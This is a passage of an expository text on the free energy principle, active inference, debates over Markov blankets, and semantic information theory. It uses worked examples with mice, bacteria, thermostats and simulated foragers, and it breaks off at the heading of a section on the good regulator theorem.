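Barlow hypothesized that sensory cells leave out whatever is predictable in their input. Later theorists proposed that prediction is the main task of the whole brain. In their view, the brain keeps a model of what causes its sensory signals, uses it to predict them, and revises its beliefs when the predictions fail. The most ambitious theory of this kind is the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have developed since the mid-2000s. They use a single quantity, variational free energy, to explain perception, learning, attention and action.

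The term "free energy principle" refers to two claims. The modest one is that researchers can predict what an animal does by modelling it as a system that minimises free energy. The much stronger one is that anything that persists behind a suitable boundary, with or without a brain, behaves as though it were inferring what lies outside. Successful predictions of animal behaviour are not evidence for this stronger claim.

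### Variational free energy

Suppose an animal receives an observation o and has to work out which hidden state s of the world produced it. Its model, p(o,s), gives the probability of each observation and state occurring together. By Bayes' theorem, the best belief about the state is the posterior, p(s|o) = p(o,s)/p(o). Computing p(o) requires summing p(o,s) over every possible state, and a world with many interacting parts has far too many states to add up.

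Variational inference, a method from statistics, avoids the sum. It starts from a guess q(s) and adjusts the guess to lower the variational free energy:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

E_q is the average over states, weighted by the guess. Since p(o,s) = p(s|o)p(o), the same quantity is

F = −ln p(o) + D(q(s)‖p(s|o))

The term −ln p(o) is the surprise of the observation, which is larger when the observation is less probable under the model. The other term is the KL divergence of the guess from the true posterior. A KL divergence is never negative, so the free energy F is never less than the surprise, and the two are equal only when the guess equals the posterior. Adjusting the guess doesn't change the surprise, so any adjustment that lowers F must bring the guess closer to the posterior.

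Suppose a mouse initially believes that cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse smells the cheese with probability 0.9 if it is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. The mouse smells cheese. The probability of that observation was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so its surprise is −ln 0.55, or 0.598 nats. The posterior probability that the cheese is on the left is 0.45/0.55, or about 82%.

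| Guess that the cheese is on the left | Surprise (nats, rounded) | KL divergence from posterior | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.598 | 1.705 | 2.303 |
| 50% | 0.598 | 0.260 | 0.857 |
| 82% | 0.598 | 0 | 0.598 |
| 100% | 0.598 | 0.201 | 0.799 |

With only two states, the mouse could have calculated the posterior directly. In harder problems, where that calculation is infeasible, the method searches within a chosen family of guesses. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that too complicated a family makes the search infeasible as well, while too simple a family may contain nothing close to the posterior.

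Free energy also equals the KL divergence of the guess from the prior, called complexity, minus the average of ln p(o|s), called accuracy. When the mouse moves from the flat guess to the correct posterior, complexity rises by 0.219 nats and accuracy by 0.479 nats. This trade-off resembles the one between information and utility in a compressed policy.

### Preferences as expectations

Once an animal has made an observation, it cannot make that observation less surprising by changing its beliefs. To reduce surprise, it has to act so that it observes something else. Active inference is the theory that animals choose their actions this way, and it treats their preferences as expectations about what they will observe.

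The modeller chooses a prior that gives high probability to the outcomes the animal needs. If a mouse's prior gives a probability of 0.99 to finding cheese, finding it has a surprise of 0.01 nats and failing to find it 4.61 nats. The logarithm of the prior serves as a utility function, so a more lopsided prior represents a stronger preference.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) point out in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that the standard formulation treats these expectations, unlike ordinary forecasts, as a fixed prior over desired outcomes. If experience updated this prior, a mouse with a run of bad luck would learn to expect hunger and would then have no reason to look for food.

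When the animal is choosing what to do, the observation has not happened yet. It therefore scores each plan π by its expected free energy, which is commonly written as

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[D(q(s|o,π)‖q(s|π))]

Here p̃(o) is the fixed prior over outcomes, and both averages run over the observations the animal would expect if it followed the plan. The first term is low when the plan probably leads to preferred outcomes. The second term subtracts the information the animal expects to gain about the hidden state. Perception minimises F for an observation that has arrived, while action minimises G for observations still to come.

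Suppose the mouse can sniff before it runs, with the same chances of smelling cheese as before. It expects the sniff to give it 0.275 nats of information about where the cheese is. If it then runs to the side where the cheese is more likely to be, given what it smelled, it finds the cheese 85% of the time instead of 50%.

Active inference can describe the thermostat as expecting a reading of 20 degrees and turning on the heater when the reading falls short. If a lamp beside the sensor keeps the reading up in a cold room, a modeller who defines the preference over the reading will call this success, while one who defines it over the room temperature will call it failure. Active inference can express both views but does not determine which preference the modeller should assign to the thermostat.

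### The dark room

Animals explore, play and look for food. If they minimise surprise, why don't they instead find a dark, silent room, where nothing is hard to predict, and stay there until they starve?

Friston, Chris Thornton and Andy Clark replied to this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012). They argued that an observation is surprising only relative to a model. Mice have evolved a model in which they are usually fed and moving around in varied surroundings. Under that model, hours of darkness and hunger are very improbable, even though each moment in the room is easy to predict from the one before. A mouse therefore finds the room surprising and leaves, whereas an animal adapted to the dark would stay.

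This reply removes the contradiction, but it moves the explanation into the prior. If a mouse leaves the room, a modeller can say that it expected light, and if it stays, that it expected darkness. Utility functions had the same problem, and the same kind of test is needed here, with the mouse's prior held fixed from one setting to the next.

The information term in G suggests another reply. A mouse in an empty room soon has nothing left to learn there, so if it is uncertain about the world outside, it has a reason to leave even when it is well fed.

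### What seeking information contributes

Kandemir and Çelikok asked when an agent does better by pursuing information. They compared active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning algorithm that explores by adding a bonus to actions whose value is still uncertain. They measured each agent by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with an agent that already knows how its environment works and acts optimally.

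They proved that ordinary active inference does badly when the reward stays the same throughout. An agent's error about an action's value shrinks with the square root of the number of times it has tried that action, so after 100 tries the typical error is a tenth of what it was. The information it expects from another try shrinks faster, in inverse proportion to the number of tries, so after 100 tries it is about a hundredth of what it was. The agent's curiosity therefore runs out while its estimates are still poor, and it can permanently give up on the best action. Its regret then grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

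Using a suitably scaled square root of the information gain fixes this, and the agent's regret then grows only with the square root of time. Its regret guarantee is at best equal to that of Bayes-UCBVI and generally somewhat worse.

Seeking information helps when the goal can change in response to what the agent has learned. The information gain does not depend on the reward, so the corrected agent has explored well enough for whatever goal comes next. Bayes-UCBVI explores based on particular rewards, so an adversary who has seen its data can pick a goal for which it has not explored enough. Kandemir and Çelikok note that the same applies to agents that set their own goals. Other methods that ignore rewards while exploring share this advantage.

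They also found a case nearly opposite to the dark room. If an agent has to learn which of its observations to group together, the information term can lead it to choose a worse action merely because that action yields many different observations.

These are mostly proofs about worst cases, so they do not show how well curiosity serves real animals. They do expose a gap in the theory: G adds information in nats to reward, but nothing in the core theory sets their relative weight. The results also suggest that curiosity is poor evidence of which goal a system has, since this kind of exploration would look the same for many different goals.

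Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, goes further and defines agency as a balance between curiosity and empowerment, where empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. The empirical support is a table that assigns six widely useful goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, to one or both of these drives. Almost any useful behaviour involves learning or control, so these goals would probably fit whether or not the definition is right.

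### Neurons in a dish

In the best-known laboratory test of the theory, *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), Takuya Isomura and colleagues grew rat cortical neurons on an array of electrodes. They stimulated the neurons with patterns that mixed signals from two hidden sources. With repeated stimulation, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some mainly to the other, so the culture had in effect separated the sources.

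Isomura and colleagues then used the neurons' responses to infer a model of the sources that the network could be using, along with its prior beliefs. From this they predicted how the neurons' connections and responses would change during learning, and the predictions matched what happened. The changes in connection strength reduced free energy, as the theory required. Drugs that made the network more or less excitable disrupted the separation of the sources, as expected if excitability encodes the network's prior beliefs.

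Predicting how learning will proceed is a harder test than fitting a model to finished results. But the prediction relied on both the free energy principle and a specific model of how neurons fire and change their connections. The researchers could describe that model as minimising free energy or simply as a set of rules for activity and learning, and the predictions would be the same. If the prediction had failed, Friston could have blamed the model and kept the principle.

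The experiment also tested only perception and learning. The neurons could not influence which stimuli came next, so they had no outcome to pursue. If the result is correct, a system can perform a simple kind of inference without having a goal under the working definition.

### From persistence to inference

In his stronger claim, Friston aims to derive a system's minimisation of free energy from the fact that the system persists, rather than assume it. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) sets out the conditions that the derivation needs, which in plain terms are as follows.

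1. The system and its surroundings change according to a fixed rule plus random noise, and in the long run they settle into a steady state in which each combination of states has a stable probability.
2. The variables fall into four groups: external, sensory, active and internal. External and internal states influence each other only through the sensory and active states.
3. The sensory and active states form a Markov blanket. For anyone who knows them, the internal states carry no further information about the external states.
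4. Noise constantly scatters the system, so its probabilities can stay stable only if something pushes it back towards more probable states. Besides this push, there may be a flow that circulates without changing the probabilities, but the circulation does not link one group of variables with another.
5. Each state of the blanket has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state, and one can work out either of these from the other.
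6. The most likely states change in the direction of the system's average flow, which is the direction that lowers free energy.

If all of this holds, the internal states change as though they encoded a belief about the external states and updated it by Bayesian inference.

A ball in a bowl of syrup illustrates some of the reasoning. When the bowl is shaken gently, the ball wanders around the bottom. If its position along one line follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the surprise of finding it 2 cm from the bottom is 2 nats greater than at the bottom. The slope of the bowl always pushes the ball towards lower surprise. If likely states count as preferred states, the bottom is the ball's preferred position, and a rock's preferred position is wherever it usually lies.

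The same rule gives a sensible answer for the bacterium only under certain conditions. The bacterium's receptors are sensory states, its flagella are active states, and the chemistry in between is internal. If it spends most of its time where food is plentiful, the rule counts it as preferring food. Over a long enough period, however, the most likely state of any particular bacterium is dead, so the rule implies that it prefers death unless we count only the time when it is alive. That restriction has to come from outside the mathematics. Even a living bacterium may spend most of its time hungry if its pond contains little food, and the rule would then wrongly count it as preferring hunger.

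Treating likely states as preferred states rules out systems that usually fail. A patient who usually spills his water would count as preferring to spill it. Ordinary active inference models avoid this problem by specifying preferred outcomes separately, but the modeller has to supply them.

Having an inside that tracks the outside does not distinguish the bacterium from the ball. One could treat the ball's surface as a blanket and its core as internal states, since the core's temperature depends on the syrup's. In a 2018 article quoted by Bruineberg and colleagues, Michael Kirchhoff and others invite readers to think of any system with a Markov blanket as "some rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated) 'agent'". This category is too broad to distinguish the ball from the mouse.

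### Objections to the derivation

Several critics deny that the derivation works even for simple systems. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examine the version in Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013). They show that the second and third conditions in the list are independent of each other. In one of their examples, inside and outside don't directly influence each other, yet they remain correlated even when the state of everything between them is known.

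Memory can prevent an animal's present sensory and active states from forming a Markov blanket. Suppose a mouse heard a cat a minute ago and is still afraid, but now hears nothing and sits as still as it would if it were calm. Everything the mouse knows about the cat came through its ears, but its fear now carries information about the cat's presence that its present sensory and active states do not.

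Some later versions assume that circulating flows do not cross between the groups, which creates another problem. Biehl and colleagues prove that the four groups then form a chain, in which sensory states no longer act directly on internal states and active states no longer act directly on external states. This makes it doubtful that "sensory" and "active" are the right names.

Their most damaging objection is that the belief a system supposedly encodes can be arbitrarily wrong. Friston had argued that the KL divergence between this belief and the true posterior has a slope of zero, so it must be at its minimum and the two must be equal. But a slope that is zero everywhere shows only that the divergence is constant, and Biehl and colleagues construct examples in which that constant is as large as one likes.

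Newer versions avoid these counterexamples by attaching the belief to the most likely internal state given the state of the blanket, instead of the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues reply that the blanket alone determines this most likely state, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the internal states. For the mouse, it might equally well belong to the eyes and muscles. They leave open whether someone can repair the derivation, and say that their objections do not affect models that simply assume an agent minimises free energy.

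Aguilera and colleagues tested the newer versions on noisy linear systems with weak connections, the simplest systems that could show the required behaviour. The fifth condition, which links the most likely internal and external states, held widely. The Markov blanket and the restriction on circulating flows held at the same time only in a narrow range of cases, where a system and its environment influence each other symmetrically. Living things usually lack this symmetry. A cell membrane, for example, handles what comes in differently from what goes out.

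The sixth condition, which treats the change in an average as the average of the changes, did worse. For systems with a history, the two can differ greatly. In simulations, the path implied by free energy drifted away from the system's true path even with very little noise. In the approximation studied, the two paths agreed only when there was no noise and the system sensed its environment without affecting it, which excludes agents because they act on their environment.

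Some defenders say that the principle describes a system's behaviour only on average. Aguilera and colleagues respond with the example of a two-variable system that spirals in towards its resting point, although its average flow, calculated as the theory requires, points away from that point. They compare the weaker claim about averages to saying that a population's actions maximise fitness on average, which reveals little about what a particular animal will do.

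The defenders conceded a good deal. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but argue that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpreted surprise and free energy, particularly their slopes and minima. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) calls the critics' derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He accepts that the version based on states is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectures that a version based on whole paths through time would restore the principle's explanatory power. This version could in principle take account of history, which the criticised version leaves out. Critics can fairly ask for a proof of the conjecture before they accept a claim about everything that persists.

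### A tool or a boundary

Even a flawless derivation would not settle what Markov blankets are. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced them in 1988 to simplify reasoning with networks of probabilities. Bruineberg and colleagues adapt one of his examples, in which a neighbour called John phones you if he hears your burglar alarm. John has tinnitus, so he sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. To estimate whether he will phone, you only need to know whether the alarm is ringing and how bad his tinnitus is. Once you know both, learning whether a burglar or a cat set off the alarm does not change the estimate. The alarm and the tinnitus are the Markov blanket of John's call, but they are not a physical surface around it.

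In *Life as we know it*, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that attracted and repelled one another at short range, and ran the simulation until they formed a clump. He recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically, picked out the eight most densely connected as internal states, and used Pearl's rule to find their Markov blanket. The blanket particles formed a ring around the internal ones, like a cell membrane.

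Bruineberg and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since the forces acted only at short range and the particles were packed together. They add that the result depended on the modeller's choices. Friston counted electrochemical influences but not the other forces in the simulation, and a different threshold for what counts as a connection would have given a different network. In their view, he and others then treated a feature of the model as a feature of the world. They call the original statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket". Scientists can use Pearl blankets without believing that Friston blankets exist. That belief needs philosophical arguments that the mathematics does not provide.

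The article drew published commentaries. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcomed the distinction but thought it too sharp, because there is a continuum between treating blankets as useful tools and treating them as real. This is reasonable, since scientists often begin to believe in what a model describes after it has proved useful, but someone must still show, case by case, that a blanket found in a model corresponds to something in the system. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, challenged the article's view of Markov blankets more directly. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) took the opposite side and argued that, even if one accepts Friston blankets, they do not achieve what the principle's supporters want from them.

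*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) connects the dispute to the difference between observing and intervening. A thinking creature has to represent where it ends and the world begins to learn what its own actions cause, so the commentary places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". A Markov blanket is only a pattern of statistical independence, so finding one does not show which parts act on which. Other ways of drawing a boundary, such as by how far a system's own past determines its future, also have to distinguish correlation from cause.

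## When a correlation means something to the system that carries it

A rock in a field warms by day and cools at night, so its temperature carries information about the weather, but nothing in the rock's future depends on that information. The state of a bacterium's receptors also carries information about its surroundings, and the bacterium may starve without that information. Mutual information does not distinguish between these two kinds of correlation. To tell them apart, one can ask what each system would lose if the correlation were destroyed.

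### Mistakes

A theory of meaning has to allow for mistakes. A frog snaps at small dark spots, which are usually flies. If someone flicks a pellet past it, the frog snaps at that too, and we say that it mistook the pellet for a fly. Information theory cannot describe this as a mistake. Suppose that 95% of the spots are flies and 5% are pellets. The activity in the frog's eye then indicates a 95% chance of a fly and a 5% chance of a pellet, which is accurate even when the spot is a pellet. Philosophers call this the problem of misrepresentation.

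One solution, teleosemantics, appeals to natural selection. The frog's ancestors left more offspring by snapping at dark spots because the spots were often flies. On this view, the signal therefore means "fly", and a frog that snaps at a pellet is making a mistake, however often it does so. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, cite the philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan among the sources of this approach but reject it for their own purposes.

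Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject teleosemantics for two reasons. It applies only to things that have undergone natural selection, which leaves out protocells and organisms that people design. It also makes meaning depend on the past, whereas they wanted a theory based only on how a system and its environment behave now. If an exact copy of a frog came together by chance in a swamp, it would catch flies as well as any other frog, but according to teleosemantics its signals would mean nothing, a result some philosophers accept.

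They also did not want to start from a utility function, because the information it picks out is meaningful to the scientist who chose the function. Instead, they used an idea from research on autonomous agents, that staying in existence is a goal nobody has to assign. They define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that it needs to continue existing.

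### The scrambling test

The theory turns this definition into a procedure:

1. Divide the world into a system X and an environment Y, and specify how probable each combination of their states is at the start, p(x₀,y₀).
2. Choose a length of time, τ, and let the system and environment run until then.
3. Measure the system's viability, which is how well it has kept itself in existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of its entropy at time τ, so V = −H(X_τ).
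4. Go back to the start and scramble the correlation. The system and environment each keep their own probabilities but become independent, so p(x₀,y₀) becomes p(x₀)p(y₀). This is like taking many systems and swapping them at random among their environments.
5. Run everything again and subtract the new viability from the old one.

The difference, ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled), is the value of the information. Because scrambling is an intervention, the test can show whether the system's survival depends on the correlation.

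Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose entropy because an organism can live in only a tiny fraction of the states its matter could take. They cite an estimate that about one in 2^46,000,000 of the possible arrangements of the atoms in the bacterium *E. coli* is a living *E. coli*. High entropy means that a system's probability is spread over many states, so little of it can fall on the few that are viable. If N states are possible and n of them are viable, then approximately

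P(viable) ≤ [log₂ N − H(X)] / [log₂ N − log₂ n]

If a system has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, of which 2¹⁰⁰ are viable, and its entropy is 550 bits, its probability of being viable is at most about one half.

We can apply the test to the mouse that chooses between left and right. Suppose it dies if it misses the cheese, and its death adds 100 bits of entropy because a dead mouse can be in many more states than a live one. Scrambling the mouse's choices makes them independent of where the cheese is, so it finds the cheese half the time.

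| Moves that match the cue | Mutual information | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 51 bits |
| 80% | 0.278 bits | 30.3 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 20% | 0.278 bits | −29.7 bits |
| 0% | 1 bit | −49 bits |

Unlike mutual information, the value of the information distinguishes the mouse that always reaches the cheese from the one that always runs away. This advance comes entirely from adding a measure of what is good for the mouse.

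### Which bits matter

The value of information measures how much a system gains from a correlation, but not how much of the correlation it needs. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings. Only the bit that specifies which of two places contains food makes a difference to its survival.

To separate the two kinds, they partially scramble the correlation by grouping some states of the environment together, so that the system can no longer distinguish between them. They then check whether viability falls, and repeat this for every possible grouping. The amount of semantic information is the smallest mutual information that leaves viability unchanged. Dividing it by the original mutual information gives the semantic efficiency, which is 1/1,001 in the example. Plotting the best achievable viability against the information kept gives a curve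 much like the one in rate–distortion theory, with viability in place of a distortion function.

In a small simulation, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places and knows which one contains food. It moves towards the food, eats as soon as it is within one place of it, and dies if it goes too long without eating. The agent has log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information about the food's location. But it can reach food in any of the three middle places without moving, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so the agent needs only 1.37 bits, for an efficiency of about 0.6.

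The value of the information was 22.1 bits, about 9.5 times the mutual information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this ratio the thermodynamic multiplier, because acquiring a bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and the benefit can be vastly greater. If a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and an agent has time to visit only one, the agent gets half a million joules less on average without the single bit that specifies the location.

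The information discussed so far is present from the start, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert call it *stored* semantic information. A system can also acquire information over time, which they call *observed* semantic information. To measure it, they use transfer entropy from the environment to the system instead of mutual information. They scramble the system's response to the environment at every step but leave the environment's response to the system unchanged.

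### Rocks, hurricanes and birds

Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe how the test would go in three cases. Rocks swapped between fields are no more likely to crumble to dust within a year, so the value of their information is very low. Hurricanes are a harder test because they need a constant supply of energy from warm water. But moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air makes little difference to whether it still exists an hour later. It needs the right conditions, but not information about which suitable place it is in. A bird that has hidden food for the winter has stored semantic information, because if someone moves it to a random forest, its memories no longer match the hiding places and it is more likely to die within the year.

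The ball in the bowl is as easy to classify as the rock. If the bowl is always the same, its state has no entropy, so there is no correlation between ball and bowl to scramble. The free energy principle, by contrast, failed to distinguish the ball from the mouse.

A bacterium swimming up a food gradient uses observed semantic information. If we scramble what its receptors register, it swims in directions unrelated to the food and, where food is patchy, should starve sooner. Kolchinsky and Wolpert contrast this bacterium with an imaginary mutant that senses the direction of food and swims the other way, for which the information has negative value. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) applies the theory to a computer model of a bacterium, on the grounds that it can feed itself without perfect knowledge of its environment and that some of what it could learn matters more than the rest.

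Whether the correlation between a room's temperature and a thermostat's state means anything to the system depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is only the thermostat, scrambling the correlation makes the room too hot or too cold, but the thermostat lasts just as long, so it has no more use for the information than a rock does. If the system includes the heater and the room, the correlation is internal, and scrambling it could make the temperature less stable and raise the system's entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest extending their method to internal correlations, but leave that for later work.

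### A simulated forager

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback, Kolchinsky and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed application to a model of animal behaviour. The model's forager moves at constant speed across a square containing about 1,000 scattered pieces of food. It burns fuel steadily and dies when it runs out. It can sense food up to four units away and collect it from one unit away. When it senses food, it turns towards the food and keeps going straight until it has collected a piece.

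The researchers scrambled the forager's information by making its aim less accurate. With noise η, the error in its direction is equally likely to take any value up to 180η degrees either way, so each detection of food gives it log₂(1/η) bits of information. They measured viability as the forager's expected lifetime and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

A moderate amount of noise made almost no difference. Beyond a threshold, lifetimes fell steeply. The threshold comes from simple geometry. A forager that sets off towards food at the edge of its range will still pass close enough to collect it if its aim is off by no more than about 14.5 degrees. In general,

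η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R)

where r is the distance at which the forager can collect food and R is the distance at which it can sense it. With r = 1 and R = 4, the critical noise is about 0.08, which corresponds to 3.64 bits. More accuracy than that is almost worthless, and less means that the forager sometimes misses its food. The gain in lifetime from one more bit peaks near this threshold.

The threshold stayed the same when the researchers changed the forager's speed, replaced the expected lifetime with other points in the distribution of lifetimes, or had the forager search in three other ways when it had no target. In this model, then, the amount of information that matters depends on the forager's body but not on fine details like these. A forager that could sense food eight units away would need 4.65 bits, because the same piece of food takes up a smaller angle at a greater distance.

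The value of the information also depends on how much food there is. A blind forager still bumps into food by accident. If it starts with its energy store half full, enough to last 0.5 time units without food, its expected lifetime in the main simulation is 0.83 units. Faster foragers sweep a larger area, and as their speed approaches a certain value, the blind forager's expected lifetime grows without limit. A sensor that a forager needs to survive in a poor environment is therefore useless in a rich one, even though the forager steers towards food in the same way in both.

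The model also exposes a weakness in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, which picks out the least information that leaves viability exactly unchanged. A forager whose aim is slightly off always loses some viability, because it travels slightly farther to each meal. Each additional bit cuts this extra distance to about a quarter of its previous value, but never to zero. A perfect sensor provides infinitely many bits, and on a strict reading all of them would be semantic. Sowinski and colleagues avoid this by setting their threshold at the point where foragers begin to miss food. Anyone who applies the test to a real animal must decide how small a loss to ignore.

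### Whose viability?

Sowinski and colleagues present viability as internal to the system, in contrast to a utility function supplied from outside. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review, also describes viability as emerging from the dynamics of an agent and its environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert had been more cautious. They stress that the scientist analysing the system chooses the viability function, and they concede that this looks like the problem they had found with utility.

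They offer three replies. First, a viability function such as negative entropy applies to any physical system, whereas a utility function usually suits only one kind of situation. Second, a system almost always has to continue existing to achieve anything else, so viability captures something that nearly all utility functions share. Third, it may be possible to derive the viability function objectively, for example from the states that the system and its environment tend to settle into. The first two replies are good reasons to take an interest in viability, but they do not make it the system's own goal. The third would do more, but it is so far only a suggestion, and it would have to avoid implying that the bottom of a bowl is good for a ball because the ball tends to settle there.

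Negative entropy is an imperfect measure of whether a system still exists. A mouse that is certain to be frozen solid has low entropy, as does one that is certain to be alive. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep its entropy low while turning into something else. A thermostat wired in reverse, which keeps the room steadily at its hottest, scores no worse than one that keeps it at 20 degrees.

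One alternative is the probability that the system is in a viable state, but that requires a list of the viable states, which nobody can write down even for *E. coli*. Another is the KL divergence between the system's state and thermal equilibrium. This has a clear physical meaning, but many systems that exchange energy with their surroundings have no equilibrium to compare with.

Later researchers have chosen viability functions to suit their subjects. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies the theory to a model of a planet and the life on it. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) defines viability as a drug's effectiveness. *Exploring Information and Communication Theories for Synthetic Cell Research* proposes that, for today's synthetic cells, performing operations that matter to the observer could provisionally replace existence as the measure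 of viability. These are sensible uses of the mathematics, but the information they identify is meaningful to a patient or an experimenter. If researchers can choose any viability function, the scrambling test measures how useful a correlation is for whatever purpose they pick.

*Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) drops viability and instead measures how much a system's future changes when information is scrambled, so nobody has to decide what counts as surviving. However, a change in the future is not in itself good or bad for anything. Scrambling would alter the future of the mouse that flees cheese as much as that of the mouse that reaches it, so the measure would again fail to distinguish them.

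### Time, and correlations that nobody uses

The result also depends on how long we wait before testing the bird. A minute after we move it, it is as healthy as before, and after a century it is dead whether or not we moved it. Its memories have value only at timescales in between. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest timescales from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, to about 100 years.

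They also propose a less arbitrary way to choose the boundary, timescale and starting probabilities, which is to search for those that give the largest amount or value of semantic information. The higher a system scored, the more it would count as an autonomous agent, so the search would find agents automatically. They leave open which of their quantities to maximise.

Such a search could turn up things that are not agents. In some landscape, the stones in dry places might be rock salt and those in wet places granite, because any salt in the wet places would have dissolved. If we swap the stones at random, some of the salt ends up in the rain and dissolves. The correlation between stone and place was therefore necessary for the stones to survive, so by the definition it is stored semantic information, even though no stone did anything with it. Observed semantic information handles this case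 better, because nothing the stones take in over time helps them last. A search based on it would be safer, but would miss the bird that relies on what it already remembers.

### Survival and goals

Even a perfect measure of survival would not be a measure of goals. Rosenblueth and colleagues' clearest example of a purposeful machine was a target-seeking torpedo, which destroys itself when it succeeds. Scrambling its information about the target would make it miss and last longer, so that information has negative value when value is measured by survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe systems that have information with negative value as behaving pathologically, but the torpedo is working as intended. Their description would also apply to a honeybee that dies from stinging a mammal to defend its hive.

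Other goals make no difference to survival. If a laboratory mouse has plenty of food in its cage, missing a piece of cheese does not shorten its life. Scrambling its information about the cheese does not reduce its viability, so all of that information counts as meaningless. Yet this mouse, which runs to the cheese wherever it is, was our clearest example of a system pursuing a goal.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that an agent usually has to exist to achieve anything. This is true of most of what animals do, and even a torpedo has to stay intact until it reaches its target. If survival helps with nearly every goal, then we learn very little about which goal a system has from knowing that it uses information to survive. For example, the scrambling test can show that a bird needs to remember where its food is, but not whether the bird is trying to eat, to raise chicks or simply to stay alive.

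The theory's account of mistakes has a similar gap. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a system misrepresents the world when its information has negative value. In a variant of their simulation, the agent moves away from the food, and the value of its information is −13.7 bits. But that agent knows exactly where the food is and goes wrong in how it responds. The frog that occasionally snaps at a pellet gains from its information on average, so the value is positive and the mistaken snap does not count as a mistake under the theory. It does under teleosemantics, where the standard for each signal does not depend on the average result.

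Some biologists would object that self-maintenance is not enough for agency. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that persisting, or returning to a preferred state after a disturbance, is too permissive a test, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. They think the cell is distinguished by where its standards come from. A user or designer gives a thermostat its function, whereas a cell's parts help maintain the organisation that allows them to keep working.

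They distinguish three conditions that other researchers often conflate. An autonomous system regenerates the structures that constrain its own processes. A goal-directed system acts in ways that favour its continued viability. An agent also anticipates possible futures and adjusts how it interacts with its environment accordingly. They add a fourth condition, open-endedness, for systems that can change what their future viability consists of.

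The scrambling test answers only part of their objection, by giving the hurricane a low score. Suppose a robot has to find a charging point before its battery runs out, and its manufacturer builds and repairs all its parts. The robot's information about the charging point could be as valuable as a bacterium's information about food, even though the robot does nothing to regenerate its own parts. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest only that a high level of semantic information is necessary for being alive, and "perhaps not sufficient". López-Díaz and Gershenson still define goal-directedness by viability, so the torpedo and the well-fed mouse are as much a problem for their account as for Kolchinsky and Wolpert's.

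## How much information it takes to steer an outcome

Kolchinsky and Wolpert started from a correlation between a system and its surroundings and asked what the system would lose without it. One can also start from a result and ask how much information a system must have used to bring it about. Information is necessary only for the part of the result that the system could not have produced by acting blindly. When bacteria released all over a dish gather around a grain of sugar, it is natural to infer that they sensed where the sugar was, but balls released all over a bowl gather at the bottom without sensing anything. Several theorems are attempts to measure the part of a result that requires information.

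### Requisite variety

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the leading cyberneticists, published a law about regulators. A disturbance X threatens to change some outcome Y, and the regulator makes a response A to prevent this. According to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator with few responses cannot hold the outcome steady against many disturbances. In terms of entropy, the law is

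H(Y) ≥ H(X) − I(X;A)

The mutual information I(X;A) cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of responses, so a regulator with only two responses can remove at most 1 bit of uncertainty.

Suppose the weather would leave an unheated room at one of 16 equally likely temperatures, each a degree apart. The temperature then has an entropy of 4 bits. A thermostat can turn on a heater that warms the room by eight degrees. It lowers this entropy most by turning on the heater for the eight coldest temperatures, which moves them onto the eight warmest. The room can then be at any of eight equally likely temperatures, so 3 bits remain.

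The law holds only if, under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, as when the heater adds eight degrees to every temperature. Thick insulation violates this condition because it brings cold and warm days close to the same indoor temperature without any variety of response. People therefore overstate the law when they cite it as proof that a regulator must be as complex as its surroundings. A regulator with enough variety can still fail, as the thermostat with reversed wiring does.

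### The good regulator theorem

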